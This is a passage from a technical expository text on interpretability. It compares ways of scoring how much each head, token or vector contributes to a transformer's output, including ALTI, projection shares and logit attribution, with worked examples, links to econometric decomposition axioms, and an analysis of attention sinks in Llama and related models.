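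The summands determine the direction of the total, so changing one summand's length can flip the sign of every share. Suppose one vector of 10 units west is added to nine vectors of 1 unit east. The total is 1 unit west, so the long vector has a share of 10 and the others have −1 each. If the long vector were 8 units instead, all the signs would flip. A negative share means only that a summand opposes the total, not that it opposes most of the other summands or that anything is wrong with it. Using $z_i \cdot r$ alone shows whether a summand agrees with the rest, but these scores no longer sum to a fixed total. Logit contributions largely avoid the problem, because the token's direction comes from the model's weights. The summands still affect the scale, and they also help determine the direction if an analyst always scores the model's top token.

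A share of zero is also ambiguous. Cunningham and Muça Cirone correctly describe it as an orthogonal contribution, meaning that the summand is perpendicular to the output, but this may be only because the other summands offset it. If $z = (0, 5)$ and the rest sum to $(1, -5)$, the total is $(1, 0)$ and $z$ has a share of zero. Deleting $z$ would change the total to $(1, -5)$, which is about five times as long and almost at a right angle to the original.

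Adding signed scores creates another version of this ambiguity. Trędowicz, Kubaty and colleagues (2026) discuss it in *READ* for a video classifier built as a state-space model, which carries information along a sequence in a running state instead of using attention. A patch of the video may score low because no block detects evidence there, or because the blocks' contributions cancel. *READ* divides the absolute value of the summed contributions by the sum of their absolute values, then multiplies the patch's score by the square of this ratio. With contributions of 5 and −4, the ratio is 1/9 and the score drops from 1 to about 0.01. In the paper's tests, this helped in some settings and hurt in others. It also moves the scores of patches with cancellation even closer to those of patches without evidence, so an analyst who wants to tell the two apart should look at the ratio itself.

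Shares grow without limit as the output vector shrinks. Vectors of 10 units east and 9 units west have shares of 10 and −9, but lengthening the second vector to 9.9 units changes the shares to 100 and −99. A head can thus have enormous within-head shares while adding almost nothing to the stream, and an average over positions can depend mostly on a few such cases. The scores of Wang and colleagues don't have this problem, because a projection onto a direction of length 1 is never longer than the summand.

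A vector can have a large share and carry no information about the input. The bias term in BERT had a share of up to 23% in the final output, though Mickus and colleagues expected it to be a side effect of the architecture without much meaning. The term varies between inputs only through the means and scales that layer normalization computes. To explain what changes between inputs, one can subtract each summand's average over many inputs, do the same for the total, and average the dot products, as the covariance result above suggests. A vector that is the same for every input then scores exactly zero. However, this score describes a set of inputs rather than the makeup of one particular vector.

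### Weak points of logit contributions

Logit contributions can also credit a vector that has nothing to do with the input. Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, found such a case in a small four-layer transformer. To track one first-layer head's output, they took its dot product with the later residual stream and divided by the squared length of the head's output, whereas the projection share divides by the squared length of the total. This gives 1 if the stream still contains the full output and 0 if nothing is left along its direction. The value stayed near 1 until the third layer, where six of the eight heads wrote in the opposite direction and together typically removed about 91% of the output. Hiding the first head's output from these later heads' value inputs stopped most of the removal.

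Janiak and colleagues then wrote four prompts whose natural next token was one the head's output happened to favor, such as "bottom" after a sentence about the top of a cupboard. The head had large logit contributions on these prompts. But when they replaced its input with 300 unrelated passages, its contributions stayed about the same, while those of other high-scoring heads changed a lot. So the head's contribution can't explain why the model chose "bottom" for that prompt. On other text from the model's training data, the head's contributions tended to come with opposite contributions from the heads that erased its output (correlation −0.70). Each contribution is a correct part of the sum, but the first head's is misleading on its own. They recommend using prompts with different correct answers and checking the scores by changing activations.

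The frozen scale causes a different error. If a summand only makes the final stream longer, normalization undoes its effect, yet it still gets a logit contribution. Trędowicz and colleagues point out that the token's direction correctly splits up the value of the logit but isn't the direction in which the logit is most sensitive. Their gradient formula implies that, for a small summand, the effect on the logit $L_t$ is approximately

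$$\ell_t(z_i) - s_i L_t$$

A summand's effect on the logit is its logit contribution minus the product of its projection share and the logit. A summand raises a positive logit only if it supplies a larger part of the logit than of the stream. With a logit of 10, a summand that contributes 1 and has a share of 10% has no effect. If its share is 30%, it lowers the logit by about 2. The effects of all summands add up to zero because making the whole stream slightly longer doesn't change the logit.

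The approximation fails for large summands. In the video model, a typical block moved the stream by 24% of its length, and the first block moved it by 97%. Trędowicz and colleagues therefore average the sensitivity over the path from the stream before each block to the stream after it. Rushing and Nanda give an expression for the logit after a component is removed, $(L_t - \ell_t)\,S/S'$, where $S$ and $S'$ are the normalization scales before and after the removal. It is exact if the removal doesn't change the output of any later component.

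Later components usually react to a summand, and it may matter mainly through its effect on them. Rushing and Nanda distinguish between directly raising the correct token's logit and producing something that later components use. A logit contribution measures only the first. For example, an early head might write a vector that later layers use to detect that the sentence is in French, without writing anything along the direction of the next French word. The projection share doesn't capture this either, since a later layer may read a direction in which the output vector is small.

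One solution is to project onto the direction that the later component reads. Yu and Ananiadou first find the neurons that directly support a token, then score earlier vectors by their dot product with those neurons' input weights. This ignores the neuron's nonlinear function, which they argue rarely changes the ranking. Oskin shows how much the choice of direction can matter for connections in the middle of a model. The correlation between what one component wrote and what the next one read was −0.02 when Oskin expressed the first in terms of output tokens and the second in terms of the reading layer. It rose to 0.28 when both were expressed in terms of the reading layer.

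Even for direct effects, a logit contribution doesn't determine the change in probability. The four logits from the earlier example, 1, 2, 3 and 4, give the first token a probability of about 3%. Adding (1.5, −0.5, −0.5, −0.5) raises this probability to 20%, while adding (1.5, −1.5, −1.5, 1.5) raises it to only 5%, because it also raises the largest logit. The centered contribution to the first token is 1.5 in both cases.

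Yu and Ananiadou therefore propose a nonlinear score, the rise in the token's log probability when the vector joins the stream that was there before it:

$$\log p(t \mid h + z) - \log p(t \mid h)$$

Here $h$ is the stream just before the addition, and the probabilities come from applying the unembedding matrix and softmax to each vector. In a removal test, this score picked out more influential neurons than seven alternatives, although it only slightly outperformed one similar to the logit contribution. The score accounts for competing tokens, but it also depends on what is already in the stream. If two tokens start with equal logits, raising one logit by 2 increases that token's log probability by 0.57. Raising it by another 2 adds only 0.11, so when two identical vectors are added in turn, the first gets a much higher score.

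## The scores compared, with one sum worked by hand

A sum of four vectors is enough to make all the scores disagree. Suppose the residual stream has only two entries, and four heads write

$$a = (6, 0), \quad b = (-5, 0), \quad c = (1, 2), \quad d = (0, 1)$$

The output vector is $y = (2, 3)$. If the first entry is distance east and the second is distance north, $a$ goes 6 units east, $b$ goes 5 units west, and the whole northward part comes from $c$ and $d$. To compute the logit contribution, we also need a token's direction. Let it be $(-1, 1)$, which is north-west. We assume that the centering is already done, that the frozen scale is 1, and that the model uses RMSNorm, which subtracts no mean.

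### Four scores for the same sum

| Summand | Length | ALTI share | Projection share | Logit contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a = (6, 0)$ | 6 | 0 | 0.92 | −6 |
| $b = (-5, 0)$ | 5 | 0 | −0.77 | 5 |
| $c = (1, 2)$ | 2.24 | 0.75 | 0.62 | 1 |
| $d = (0, 1)$ | 1 | 0.25 | 0.23 | 1 |
| Sum | 14.24 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Each column ranks the vectors in a different order. By length, $a$ and $b$ come first, although together they change the total by only one unit. The length of $y$ is 3.61, and the lengths of the four vectors add up to almost four times that.

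ALTI also ranks $a$ and $b$ last. Deleting $c$ would leave $(1, 1)$ and cut the total's Manhattan length from 5 to 2. Deleting $d$ would leave $(2, 2)$ and cut it to 4. The reductions are 3 and 1, so $c$ gets a share of 0.75 and $d$ gets 0.25. Deleting $a$ would leave $(-4, 3)$, with a Manhattan length of 7, and deleting $b$ would leave $(7, 3)$, with a length of 10. Both deletions make the total longer, so both vectors score zero. The vector $b$ points away from the total, while $a$ points roughly toward it, at an angle of 56 degrees, but extends 6 units east when the total extends only 2.

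By projection share, $a$ is first again and $b$ is still last. In a dot product with $y = (2, 3)$, each unit east counts 2 and each unit north counts 3, so the four vectors get 12, −10, 8 and 3, out of a total of 13. This score doesn't penalize overshooting. $c$ scores close to $a$, though it is only a little over a third as long, because its direction is only 7 degrees off the output's.

Each unit north adds 1 to the logit, and each unit east subtracts 1. This reverses the order of $a$ and $b$. $b$ opposes the output vector more than any other summand does, but it also raises the token's logit the most. This is possible because the output vector is at an angle of about 79 degrees to the token's direction, so a summand's agreement with one is a poor guide to its agreement with the other. $b$ moves the total west, which raises this token's logit. With the scale frozen, deleting $b$ would lower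 the logit from 1 to −4, and deleting $a$ would raise it to 7. Someone who used projection shares to look for the head that promotes the token would pick $a$, the only one of the four summands that lowers its logit.

$c$ and $d$ also tie on this score, although $c$ scores much higher than $d$ on the other three. $c$ goes one unit further north, which helps the token, but it also goes one unit east, which cancels the gain.

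### Merging summands and rotating the axes

Now suppose that two heads write $a$ and $b$ for the same attended token. An analyst who lists tokens instead of head-token pairs would add them into one summand, $a + b = (1, 0)$. This leaves $c$, $d$ and the output vector unchanged.

The merged vector's projection share is 0.92 − 0.77 = 0.15, and its logit contribution is −6 + 5 = −1. Both scores are dot products with a fixed direction, so a group's score is the sum of its members' scores, and merging does not change the scores of $c$ and $d$. This is convenient for an analysis like that of Mickus and colleagues, who group everything in BERT into four terms, because splitting one term would not change the shares of the other three.

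Lengths behave very differently. The two vectors had a combined length of 11, and the merged vector has a length of 1.

ALTI's shares change for every vector in the list. The merged vector gets 0.2, although both its parts had zero, while $c$ falls from 0.75 to 0.6 and $d$ from 0.25 to 0.2. Deleting $c$ would still cut the Manhattan length by 3, and deleting $d$ would still cut it by 1. Their shares fall only because the merged vector's score of 1 increases the total that each score is divided by (from 4 to 5). If we divided by the Manhattan length of $y$ instead, $c$ would get 0.6 and $d$ 0.2 both before and after the merger, but the shares would no longer have to sum to 1 (before the merger, they would sum to 0.8).

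Next, we keep the same four arrows but turn the axes by 45 degrees. Euclidean lengths and angles don't depend on the axes, so the norm scores, projection shares and logit contributions stay the same, as long as we express the token's direction in the new axes too. Manhattan lengths do depend on the axes. The length of $y$ falls from 5 to 4.24, deleting $c$ leaves 1.41 instead of 2, and deleting $d$ leaves 2.83 instead of 4. ALTI's share for $c$ therefore falls from 0.75 to 0.67, and its share for $d$ rises from 0.25 to 0.33. With Euclidean distance, the shares would be 0.74 and 0.26 in both sets of axes.

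How much this matters depends on whether the model's axes are meaningful. In a model with RMSNorm, we can merge the gains into the next weight matrices, rotate the whole residual stream and adjust every matrix that reads from it or writes to it. The outputs stay exactly the same, but ALTI's shares can change. But certain axes do seem to become special during training, namely the outlier dimensions that led Ferrando and colleagues to choose Manhattan distance.

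### How the scores are related

Recall that a summand's dot product with the output is halfway between what the summand adds to the total's squared length if it comes first and what it adds if it comes last. In the example:

| Summand | Rise if added first | Rise if added last | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ | 36 | −12 | 12 |
| $b$ | 25 | −45 | −10 |
| $c$ | 5 | 11 | 8 |
| $d$ | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| Sum | 67 | −41 | 13 |

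The first column gives the squared norm score, the second gives the sign of the Euclidean distance score, and the third, divided by 13, gives the projection share. Only the third column sums to the squared length of $y$, because the first leaves out the interactions between summands and the second counts each of them twice.

The average is also the summand's Shapley value, and pairing every order of adding the vectors with its reverse gives a quick way to calculate it. In some order, let $q$ be the sum of the vectors that come before $z_i$ and $r$ the sum of those that come after it, so that $y = q + z_i + r$. Adding $z_i$ raises the squared length by $\|z_i\|^2 + 2\,z_i \cdot q$. In the reverse order the vectors in $r$ come first, and the rise is $\|z_i\|^2 + 2\,z_i\cdot r$. The average of the two is

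$$\|z_i\|^2 + z_i \cdot (q + r) = z_i \cdot (z_i + q + r) = z_i \cdot y$$

The amount a vector adds to the squared length, averaged over an order and its reverse, is $z_i \cdot y$. Every order has a reverse, so the average over all orders is also $z_i \cdot y$. In the order $a, b, c, d$, for example, the squared length of the running sum goes from 0 to 36, then 1, 8 and 13, so the four vectors add 36, −35, 7 and 5. In the reverse order it goes from 0 to 1, then 10, 25 and 13, so $d$ adds 1, $c$ adds 9, $b$ adds 15 and $a$ adds −12. Averaging each vector's two amounts gives 12 for $a$, −10 for $b$, 8 for $c$ and 3 for $d$, which are their values of $z_i \cdot y$.

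Any order and its reverse are therefore enough. Shapley values usually take a lot of computation because 20 members can join in about 2.4 quintillion orders. Here we need one dot product per summand.

The proof also covers some cases in which only certain orders are allowed. If the heads of each layer have to join one after another, the reverse of any allowed order is also allowed, so the average doesn't change. It does change if we allow only the order in which the model writes. If $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$ come from successive layers, that order gives them scores of 36, −35, 7 and 5. These also sum to 13, but $b$'s score drops from −10 to −35 because it now includes all of $b$'s interaction with the earlier vector $a$, rather than half.

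The argument for the Shapley value rests on four conditions listed in *Variance Allocation and Shapley Value*. The scores must add up to the result of the whole group. Two members who would add the same amount to any set of others must get the same score. A member who never adds anything must get zero. And if we add two measures of the result, their scores must add too. Only the Shapley value meets all four. When the result is a squared length, the third condition applies only to the zero vector, because a vector on its own has a squared length of $\|z_i\|^2$. A summand with a projection share of zero usually changes the squared length in most orders of adding the summands, but the changes average to zero.

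We use the squared length rather than the length mostly because the arithmetic works. *Variance Allocation and Shapley Value* gives an example without the square, using three uncorrelated quantities with standard deviations of 1, 2 and 3. Perpendicular vectors of those lengths give the same numbers. The Shapley values of the two larger ones sum to 3.30, but if we merge them first, the merged one gets 3.17. The unsquared version therefore fails the merging test, which the squared version passes. *Portfolio risk allocation through Shapley value* (2021), which applies the same idea to investments, also reports no known closed formula for the unsquared version.

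### The same rule in economics and statistics

Two other fields arrived at this rule decades before anyone applied it to transformers. In economics, Shorrocks (1982), in *Inequality Decomposition by Factor Components*, asked how much each source of income, such as earnings, investments or transfer payments, contributes to the inequality of total incomes. He set out some basic principles that an answer should follow and worked out what they imply. Chantreuil and Trannoy (2011), in *Inequality decomposition values*, restate them as six axioms:

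1. The contributions add up to the total inequality.
2. Contributions change continuously with incomes, and the labels of the sources don't matter.
3. The labels of the people don't matter either.
4. If there are just two sources, and one pays the same amounts as the other but to different people, they contribute equally.
5. A source that pays everyone the same amount contributes nothing.
6. The contribution of one source doesn't depend on how finely the others are divided.

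The only rule that satisfies all six axioms defines a source's share as its covariance with total income, divided by the variance of total income. In a transformer, each entry of a vector corresponds to a person and each summand to a source of income. Shorrocks's share is then the projection share, calculated after subtracting each vector's mean, which layer normalization does anyway. ALTI violates the sixth axiom, as we saw when $c$'s share fell from 0.75 to 0.6.

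Surprisingly, the theorem gives the same shares for every index of inequality. Chantreuil and Trannoy find this hard to accept, because indices differ in what they are sensitive to. In one of their examples, ten people have two sources of income with the same average. Eight people get 1 from each source. The other two get 100 and 892 from the first source, and 484 and 508 from the second. Shorrocks's rule attributes 59.9% of the inequality to the first source. A standard decomposition of the Gini index, which reacts less to differences among the rich, attributes 52.3% to it. They also dispute the fifth axiom. An equal payment to everyone lowers any index that measures inequality relative to average income, so they argue that such a payment should get a negative contribution.

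They prefer to compute a Shapley value for the chosen index. This gives Shorrocks's rule again when the index is the variance, but it can violate the sixth axiom with other indices. In another of their examples, wages contribute 0.049 to a Gini index of 0.203 when capital income and social allowances are separate sources, but 0.091 when those two are combined.

Their objection also applies to vectors. The projection share divides up the squared length of the output, but later layers may not depend on squared length. A logit depends on the output's component along a single direction, and scoring by that component in the worked example ranked $b$ first instead of last. Still, the theorem shows that for mean-subtracted vectors, any set of shares other than the projection shares violates at least one of the six axioms.

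The second field is regression, which predicts an outcome by multiplying several variables by coefficients and adding the results. To measure each variable's importance for the prediction, Hoffman suggested in 1960 multiplying its standardized coefficient by its correlation with the outcome, and Pratt defended this measure in 1987. *On Measuring the Relative Importance of Explanatory Variables in a Logistic Regression* (Thomas, Zhu and colleagues, 2008) explains the geometry. With $N$ observations, each variable times its coefficient is a vector with $N$ entries, and these vectors add up to the vector of predictions. If we project each of them onto the vector of predictions and divide by the length of the vector of predictions, we get exactly the projection share, which equals Pratt's measure as a fraction of the variance that the regression explains.

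Pratt derived the measure from axioms too, and it is the only one that satisfies them all. Grömping (2015), in *Variable importance in regression models*, goes through five of them. Three are fairly uncontroversial. Importance should depend only on the means, variances and covariances of the variables. It shouldn't change if we measure a variable in different units. And adding a variable of pure noise to a group shouldn't change the importance of the group. The other two hold for Pratt's measure alone:

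- Take $m + n$ variables that are all equally correlated with each other and have equal effects. If we add up $m$ of them to make one variable and the other $n$ to make a second, the importance of the two should be in the ratio $m$ to $n$.
- If we replace a group of variables by an equivalent set of combinations of them, the importance of the group relative to the other variables should stay the same.

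Grömping rejects both, the first because it seems plausible only when the variables are uncorrelated, and the second because new combinations have different covariances with the variables outside the group. The second objection applies less to a sum of vectors, because however we split a group of summands, their sum is the same, and so is its dot product with everything else. A head's output should therefore have the same share whether we split it by attended token or in some other way.

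The main complaint about Pratt's measure is that it can be negative. Grömping writes that critics have "almost ridiculed" it for this, and *High-dimensional regression and variable selection using CAR scores* (2010) lists this as one of two severe defects, along with the measure's unclear link to the original regression equation. Its defenders include Thomas, Hughes and Zumbo, in *On Variable Importance in Linear Regression* (1998), and Thomas, Kwan and Zumbo, in *In defense of Pratt's variable importance axioms* (2018), which replies directly to Grömping. According to Grömping, even the measure's advocates treat negative values as abnormal and want to know their cause before drawing conclusions.

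In regression, people usually want to divide explained variance into parts, and a negative part is hard to make sense of. In a residual stream, a negative score means that the vector opposes the total, which analysts often want to know.

Grömping's *Estimators of Relative Importance in Linear Regression Based on Variance Decomposition* discusses a replacement for Pratt's measure called LMG, after Lindeman, Merenda and Gold. LMG adds the variables one at a time, refits all the coefficients at every step, records how much the explained variance rises, and averages over all orders. Like Pratt's measure, LMG is a Shapley value, but it is never negative, because a refitted regression can't explain less after gaining a variable. LMG rescales the variables already in the sum at each step to fit the outcome as well as possible, while Pratt's measure keeps them as they are in the full regression.

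Suppose two vectors have lengths 2 and 1, with a cosine of −0.8 between them. Their dot product is −1.6, and their sum has a squared length of 1.8. The projection shares are 2.4/1.8 and −0.6/1.8, or 133% and −33%. Grömping's formula for two variables gives LMG shares of 80% and 20%. The shorter vector's LMG share is positive because, with the right coefficient, that vector would predict part of the total, even though its projection onto the total is negative.

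LMG can give a share to a vector that isn't in the sum. If a variable has a coefficient of zero but a correlation of 0.8 with the only other variable, the same formula gives it 32% of the explained variance. Grömping defends this for regression, since such a variable may still influence the outcome through the other one. But here we are asking what an existing vector is made of, so a summand of zero should get nothing. No one rescales the remaining vectors when a model runs, so the version with fixed coefficients is the right one here.

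### Properties of the four scores

The table lists the scores' main properties, with attention weights and normalization scales held fixed.

| | Norm score | ALTI share | Projection share | Logit contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign | Never negative | Never negative; zero if deleting the summand doesn't reduce the output's Manhattan length | Negative if the summand opposes the output | Negative if the summand lowers the token's logit |
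| Merging two summands | Merged length lies anywhere between the difference and the sum of the two lengths | Can change every share, including those of other summands | The two shares add; others stay the same | The two contributions add; others stay the same |
| Rotating the axes | No change | Can change the shares | No change | No change, if the token's direction rotates too |
| Two long summands that cancel | Both score high | Both score zero if they are at least twice as long as the output | Opposite signs, often above 1 in size, unless the pair is perpendicular to the output | Opposite signs, unless the pair is perpendicular to the token's direction |
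| Total of all scores | Not fixed; at least the length of the output | 1, unless every summand scores zero | 1, unless the output is zero | The token's logit minus the average logit |

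## What the scores say about tokens inside attention

Token rankings differ between scores because a head's projected value vectors differ in length and direction. In BERT, lengths varied by about 22% within a typical head, and the separator token's vectors were short where it received high attention. Kobayashi and colleagues traced most of the variation in length to the heads' matrices. The vectors entering a head varied in length by only 12%, while the matrices in each sampled head stretched some directions at least 1.8 times as much as others. When the team excluded special tokens, periods and commas, rare words had longer vectors and received slightly more attention (correlation 0.28).

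Unlike that study, Cunningham and Muça Cirone measured directions, using Llama-3.1-8B. Over randomly chosen token pairs from all layers and heads, the cosine between a projected value vector and the output averaged about 0.012. Vectors pointing against the output therefore roughly balance those pointing along it, and the norm score does not distinguish between the two.

This doesn't mean that the vectors cancel almost completely when a head adds them up. The average counts every pair equally, including the many pairs with almost no attention. If we instead weight each cosine by the token's norm score, the average within a head with output $o$ is

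$$\frac{\sum_j \|z_j\|\cos(z_j, o)}{\sum_j \|z_j\|} = \frac{\|o\|}{\sum_j \|z_j\|}$$

because the projections onto the output's direction add up to the output's length. This weighted average is 1 if all the vectors point the same way, and it approaches 0 as they cancel. It can't be negative, however many tokens oppose the output.

Cunningham and Muça Cirone also measured how the logarithms of the projection share's three factors correlate, using 32 sequences of 128 tokens. The correlations were −0.287 for attention and relative length, 0.147 for attention and cosine, and −0.070 for length and cosine. The strongest accounts for only about 8% of the variance, so no factor is a good substitute for another. But taking logarithms meant dropping the cosine's sign, so a token with a cosine of 0.5 counts the same as one with −0.5, and we can't tell from the 0.147 whether highly attended tokens tend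 to support the output.

### The first token's vector

In many language models, the first token gets far more attention than its content seems to justify. Researchers call such a token an attention sink. *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention* (Mudarisov, Burtsev and colleagues, 2026) measured value vectors in five Llama, Gemma and Mistral models, before multiplication by the output matrix. The first token's vector was typically 5% to 30% as long as the median vector in the same head, while the other tokens' lengths varied little within a head. Length therefore mainly separates the first token from the rest, and the norm score should rank the other tokens in much the same order as attention does.

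Even a short vector can have the highest norm score if it gets enough attention. Mudarisov and colleagues recorded which token had the largest product of attention and vector length at each position, then labeled each head by the token that most often had the highest score. This was the first token in 20 to 24% of heads in Llama-2-7B, 41% in Mistral-7B and about 60% in Llama-3.2-1B. So multiplying by length lowers the first token's score, but it often remains the highest.

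The first token's vector also points in an unusual direction. In Llama-3.1-8B, Cunningham and Muça Cirone found that its cosine with the other tokens' vectors was about −0.2 across layers, while the others had cosines of about 0.2 with each other. Mudarisov and colleagues found that the first token's cosine with the others was typically −0.1 to −0.2 in all five of their models. The other tokens' cosines with each other were about 0.1 in the Llama and Mistral models and 0.4 in the Gemma models.

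A cosine of −0.2 is an angle of 102 degrees, which is much closer to perpendicular than to opposite. The token's vector is more opposed to the average of many other tokens' vectors than to each one separately, because the others share a direction. Suppose the other vectors all have length 1 and a cosine of 0.2 with each other. The average of a large number of them has length $\sqrt{0.2}$, or about 0.45. If the first token's vector has a cosine of −0.2 with each of them, its cosine with their average is −0.2/0.45, or about −0.45, which is an angle of 117 degrees.

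### One head, four scores

These cosines measure how the first token relates to the other tokens. Its relation to the output can differ because the output includes the first token's own vector, multiplied by a large attention weight.

In this example, a head has the cosines above, and the first token's vector has length 0.2. The head spreads its remaining attention evenly over many other tokens. The table shows the first token's share under each score for three levels of attention to that token. The distance share uses Euclidean distance because a share based on Manhattan distance would depend on the axes.

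| Attention to the first token | 40% | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norm score, as a share of all norm scores | 12% | 32% | 64% |
| Distance share | 0% | 13% | 100% |
| Projection share | −5% | 54% | 106% |
| Length of the head's output | 0.24 | 0.14 | 0.16 |

At 40%, the other tokens determine the output's direction and the first token opposes it. At 90%, the first token determines the direction and all the others oppose it. If $\alpha$ is the attention to the first token, its dot product with the output is

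$$0.2\alpha\,\big(0.2\alpha - 0.2(1-\alpha)\big)$$

which is positive when $\alpha$ is above 50%. A sink can therefore point against every other token and still have a positive projection share.

The projection share is 70%, four times the distance share. Deleting the first token's vector would shorten the output only from 0.144 to 0.134, because that vector cancels part of the other vectors, and deleting it would restore that part. The distance score measures only this net loss of length.

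ALTI would give a similar result if we applied it to this head alone, although its exact values would depend on the axes. If deleting an opposing first token would increase the output's Manhattan length, ALTI gives that token zero and scales up the other shares so that they sum to 1. The first token then looks as if it had received no attention. In a head like the one at 90%, the other tokens could all get zero instead.

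The full method scores each token against the attention block's output, which Ferrando and colleagues define to include the incoming residual vector. If the residual vector makes up most of that output, the first token's score depends mainly on whether its summand aligns with the residual vector. We can't determine this from the first token's cosine of −0.2 with the other tokens.

Mudarisov and colleagues measured distances to a partial sum in real attention heads. They added up the weighted vectors of the most attended tokens and checked whether these vectors lay closer to their sum than the other tokens' vectors did. In Llama-3.2-1B, with the 16 most attended tokens, a combined score for this separation was about 0.6 without the first token and 0.15 with it, where 1 would be perfect. As the paper acknowledges, heads that attend strongly to the first token may also differ in other ways,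 so the first token may not cause the whole drop.

### Average scores for the first token

Cunningham and Muça Cirone report three average scores for the first token in Llama models, taken over layers and positions:

| Average for the first token | Llama 1B | Llama 3B | Llama 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 0.632 | 0.708 | 0.708 |
| Norm score | 0.147 | 0.159 | 0.159 |
| Projection share | 0.243 | 0.142 | 0.142 |

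The paper concludes that accounting for length reduces the first token's importance in every model and that accounting for direction reduces it further. In the 1B model, however, the projection share is higher than the norm score. The 3B and 8B models have identical figures for all three scores. This is probably a copying error, since the paper's entropy figures for the two models differ, and it isn't clear which model the scores belong to.

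A bigger problem is that the three scores have different scales. The norm score is a length, with no fixed total. If we made every value vector in the model ten times as long and adjusted the later layers to compensate, the norm score would rise from 0.159 to 1.59, while the other two scores would stay the same. We therefore can't learn anything about direction by comparing 0.142 with 0.159.

Attention weights and projection shares are easier to compare. The paper averages attention over heads and sums projection shares over heads, so both add up to 1 over all tokens. But the attention average counts every head equally, while the projection sum weights each head by how much it adds to the block's output.

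Suppose head A gives all its attention to the first token and writes 1 unit. Head B gives the first token 40% of its attention, but the token's vector in that head is zero, and B writes 9 units in the same direction as A. The first token's average attention is 70%, and its projection share of the block's output is 10%. Its within-head shares are 100% and 0%, which average 50%. The drop from 50% to 10% makes up most of the gap between 70% and 10%, and it occurs because head A writes much less than head B, which is unrelated to the first token's direction.

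So the first token's fivefold drop in the 8B model, from 0.708 to 0.142, which the paper attributes to suppression by value geometry, combines effects within heads with differences between heads. The average could also be small because large positive and negative shares cancel. It is still positive, so on average the first token's vectors slightly support the block's output, even though they point against the other tokens' vectors.

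### Which factors distinguish the tokens?

To find out which factors account for the differences in projection share, Cunningham and Muça Cirone multiplied two of the three factors at a time, fitted a straight line from the product to the share, and computed $R^2$, the fraction of the variance that the line explains. Each fit used 5 million sampled data points from Llama-3.1-8B. The results on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, were:

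| Factors multiplied | First token | Later tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Attention and relative length | 0.157 | 0.579 |
| Attention and cosine | 0.611 | 0.834 |
| Relative length and cosine | 0.725 | 0.021 |

On school math problems, every value was within 0.04 of these. (An appendix prints the same FineWeb-Edu values but labels the factors as logarithms, presumably by mistake.)

The first row uses the norm score divided by the output's length. For later tokens, it predicts the projection share fairly well, but the pair of attention and cosine predicts it better, as we'd expect if the lengths vary little. For the first token, the norm score predicts the share poorly, and the best pair doesn't include attention.

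Pooling all the tokens reverses the order of the first two rows. Attention and length then explain 0.489 of the variance, while attention and cosine explain 0.305. This is probably because the product of attention and cosine leaves out length, so it overrates the first token, which has high attention but a short vector. Someone who looked only at the pooled result would conclude that length matters more than direction, which is wrong for both groups.

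These results don't show that the projection share is a good measure of importance. The share is defined as the product of the three factors, so together they would explain all of its variance in any model, even an untrained one. The regression only describes which factors vary. If the first token always got 70% of the attention, attention would explain none of the variation in its share, but halving that attention would still halve its weighted vector. The paper's claim that the first token's contribution is independent of its attention is therefore too strong.

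The same caution applies to another result in the paper, a correlation of 0.949 between a token's cosine with the head's output and its share divided by its attention weight, because that ratio is the cosine multiplied by the relative length.

Cunningham and Muça Cirone also used entropy to compare how evenly each score spreads over the tokens. Higher entropy means a more even spread. The last column gives the number of equally scored tokens that would have the same entropy as the later tokens, assuming the entropy was calculated with natural logarithms.

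| Score in Llama 8B | Entropy, all tokens | Entropy, later tokens | Equivalent number of later tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 1.21 | 2.61 | 13.6 |
| Norm score | 2.30 | 2.58 | 13.2 |
| Projection share (absolute value) | 1.79 | 2.27 | 9.7 |

Attention looks highly concentrated only because so much of it goes to the first token. Among later tokens, adding length to the score barely changes the entropy, and adding direction lowers it by 0.31. According to the paper, this is evidence that direction concentrates contributions on fewer tokens.

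That description is accurate, but random directions would have a similar effect. Suppose a head spreads its attention evenly over many tokens with vectors of equal length, and the cosines are random and follow a bell-shaped distribution around zero. Multiplying the attention weights by the absolute cosines then lowers the entropy by about 0.28 on average, or by less if a few tokens already have most of the attention. The measured drop is therefore weak evidence that direction picks out the important tokens. A token that strongly opposes the output can also raise the concentration, because the score uses absolute values.

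### Do sinks cancel other tokens or just add nothing?

A common explanation for sinks is that attention weights must sum to 1 even when a head has nothing useful to add. The head can then attend to a token with a tiny value vector and write almost nothing. Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, work out how short that vector has to be. Suppose the sink gets at least $1-\epsilon$ of the attention, the output is no longer than $\delta$, and the longest value vector has length $V$. Then the sink's value vector $v_s$ satisfies

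$$\|v_s\| \le \frac{\delta + \epsilon V}{1-\epsilon}$$

The sink's weighted vector equals the output minus the other tokens' weighted vectors, whose sum is no longer than $\epsilon V$, where $\epsilon$ is those tokens' share of the attention and $V$ is the length of the longest value vector. If the sink gets 95% of the attention and the output is at most 5% as long as the longest value vector, the sink's value vector can be at most 11% as long. If the sink gets 70%, the limit rises to 50%. The output could then also be short because the sink's weighted vector cancels those of the other tokens.

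Cunningham and Muça Cirone argue that sinks do cancel other tokens. Let $v_1$ be the first token's projected value vector and $w$ the average of the others, weighted by their attention. If $w$ stays fixed as the attention $\alpha$ to the first token changes, the squared length of the output is

$$\|o\|^2 = \alpha^2\|v_1\|^2 + 2\alpha(1-\alpha)\,v_1\cdot w + (1-\alpha)^2\|w\|^2$$

When $v_1 \cdot w$ is negative, the output is shortest at some value of $\alpha$ below 1. In the example head, the output's length reaches its minimum of 0.141 at 75% attention and rises to 0.2 at 100%. In the formula, the length of $w$ and its dot product with $v_1$ are assumed to be constant within each head. The straight-line fits that test this assumption had median $R^2$ values above 0.8 and 0.7 in most layers of Llama-3.1-8B. The correct value for $\|w\|$ is the length of the other vectors' average, which is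 0.45 in the example. The main text instead describes it as their average length, which is 1.

At the minimum, a small shift of attention toward the first token doesn't change the output's length, so $v_1$ and $w$ have equal dot products with the output. The first token's projection share then equals its attention weight. Its share is below its weight when it gets less attention than this and above its weight when it gets more, as in the table for the example head.

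The paper also suggests that sinks exist to remove unwanted drift, which many small attention weights would otherwise add along the other tokens' common direction. Its evidence is that short head outputs point outside the cone containing 90% of the other tokens' vectors, but fall inside it without the sink's vector. Geometry almost guarantees the latter, because without the sink the output is a sum of the other vectors with positive weights, and any such sum of vectors inside a cone stays inside it. The result shows that the sink changes the output's direction, but not that the change is useful.

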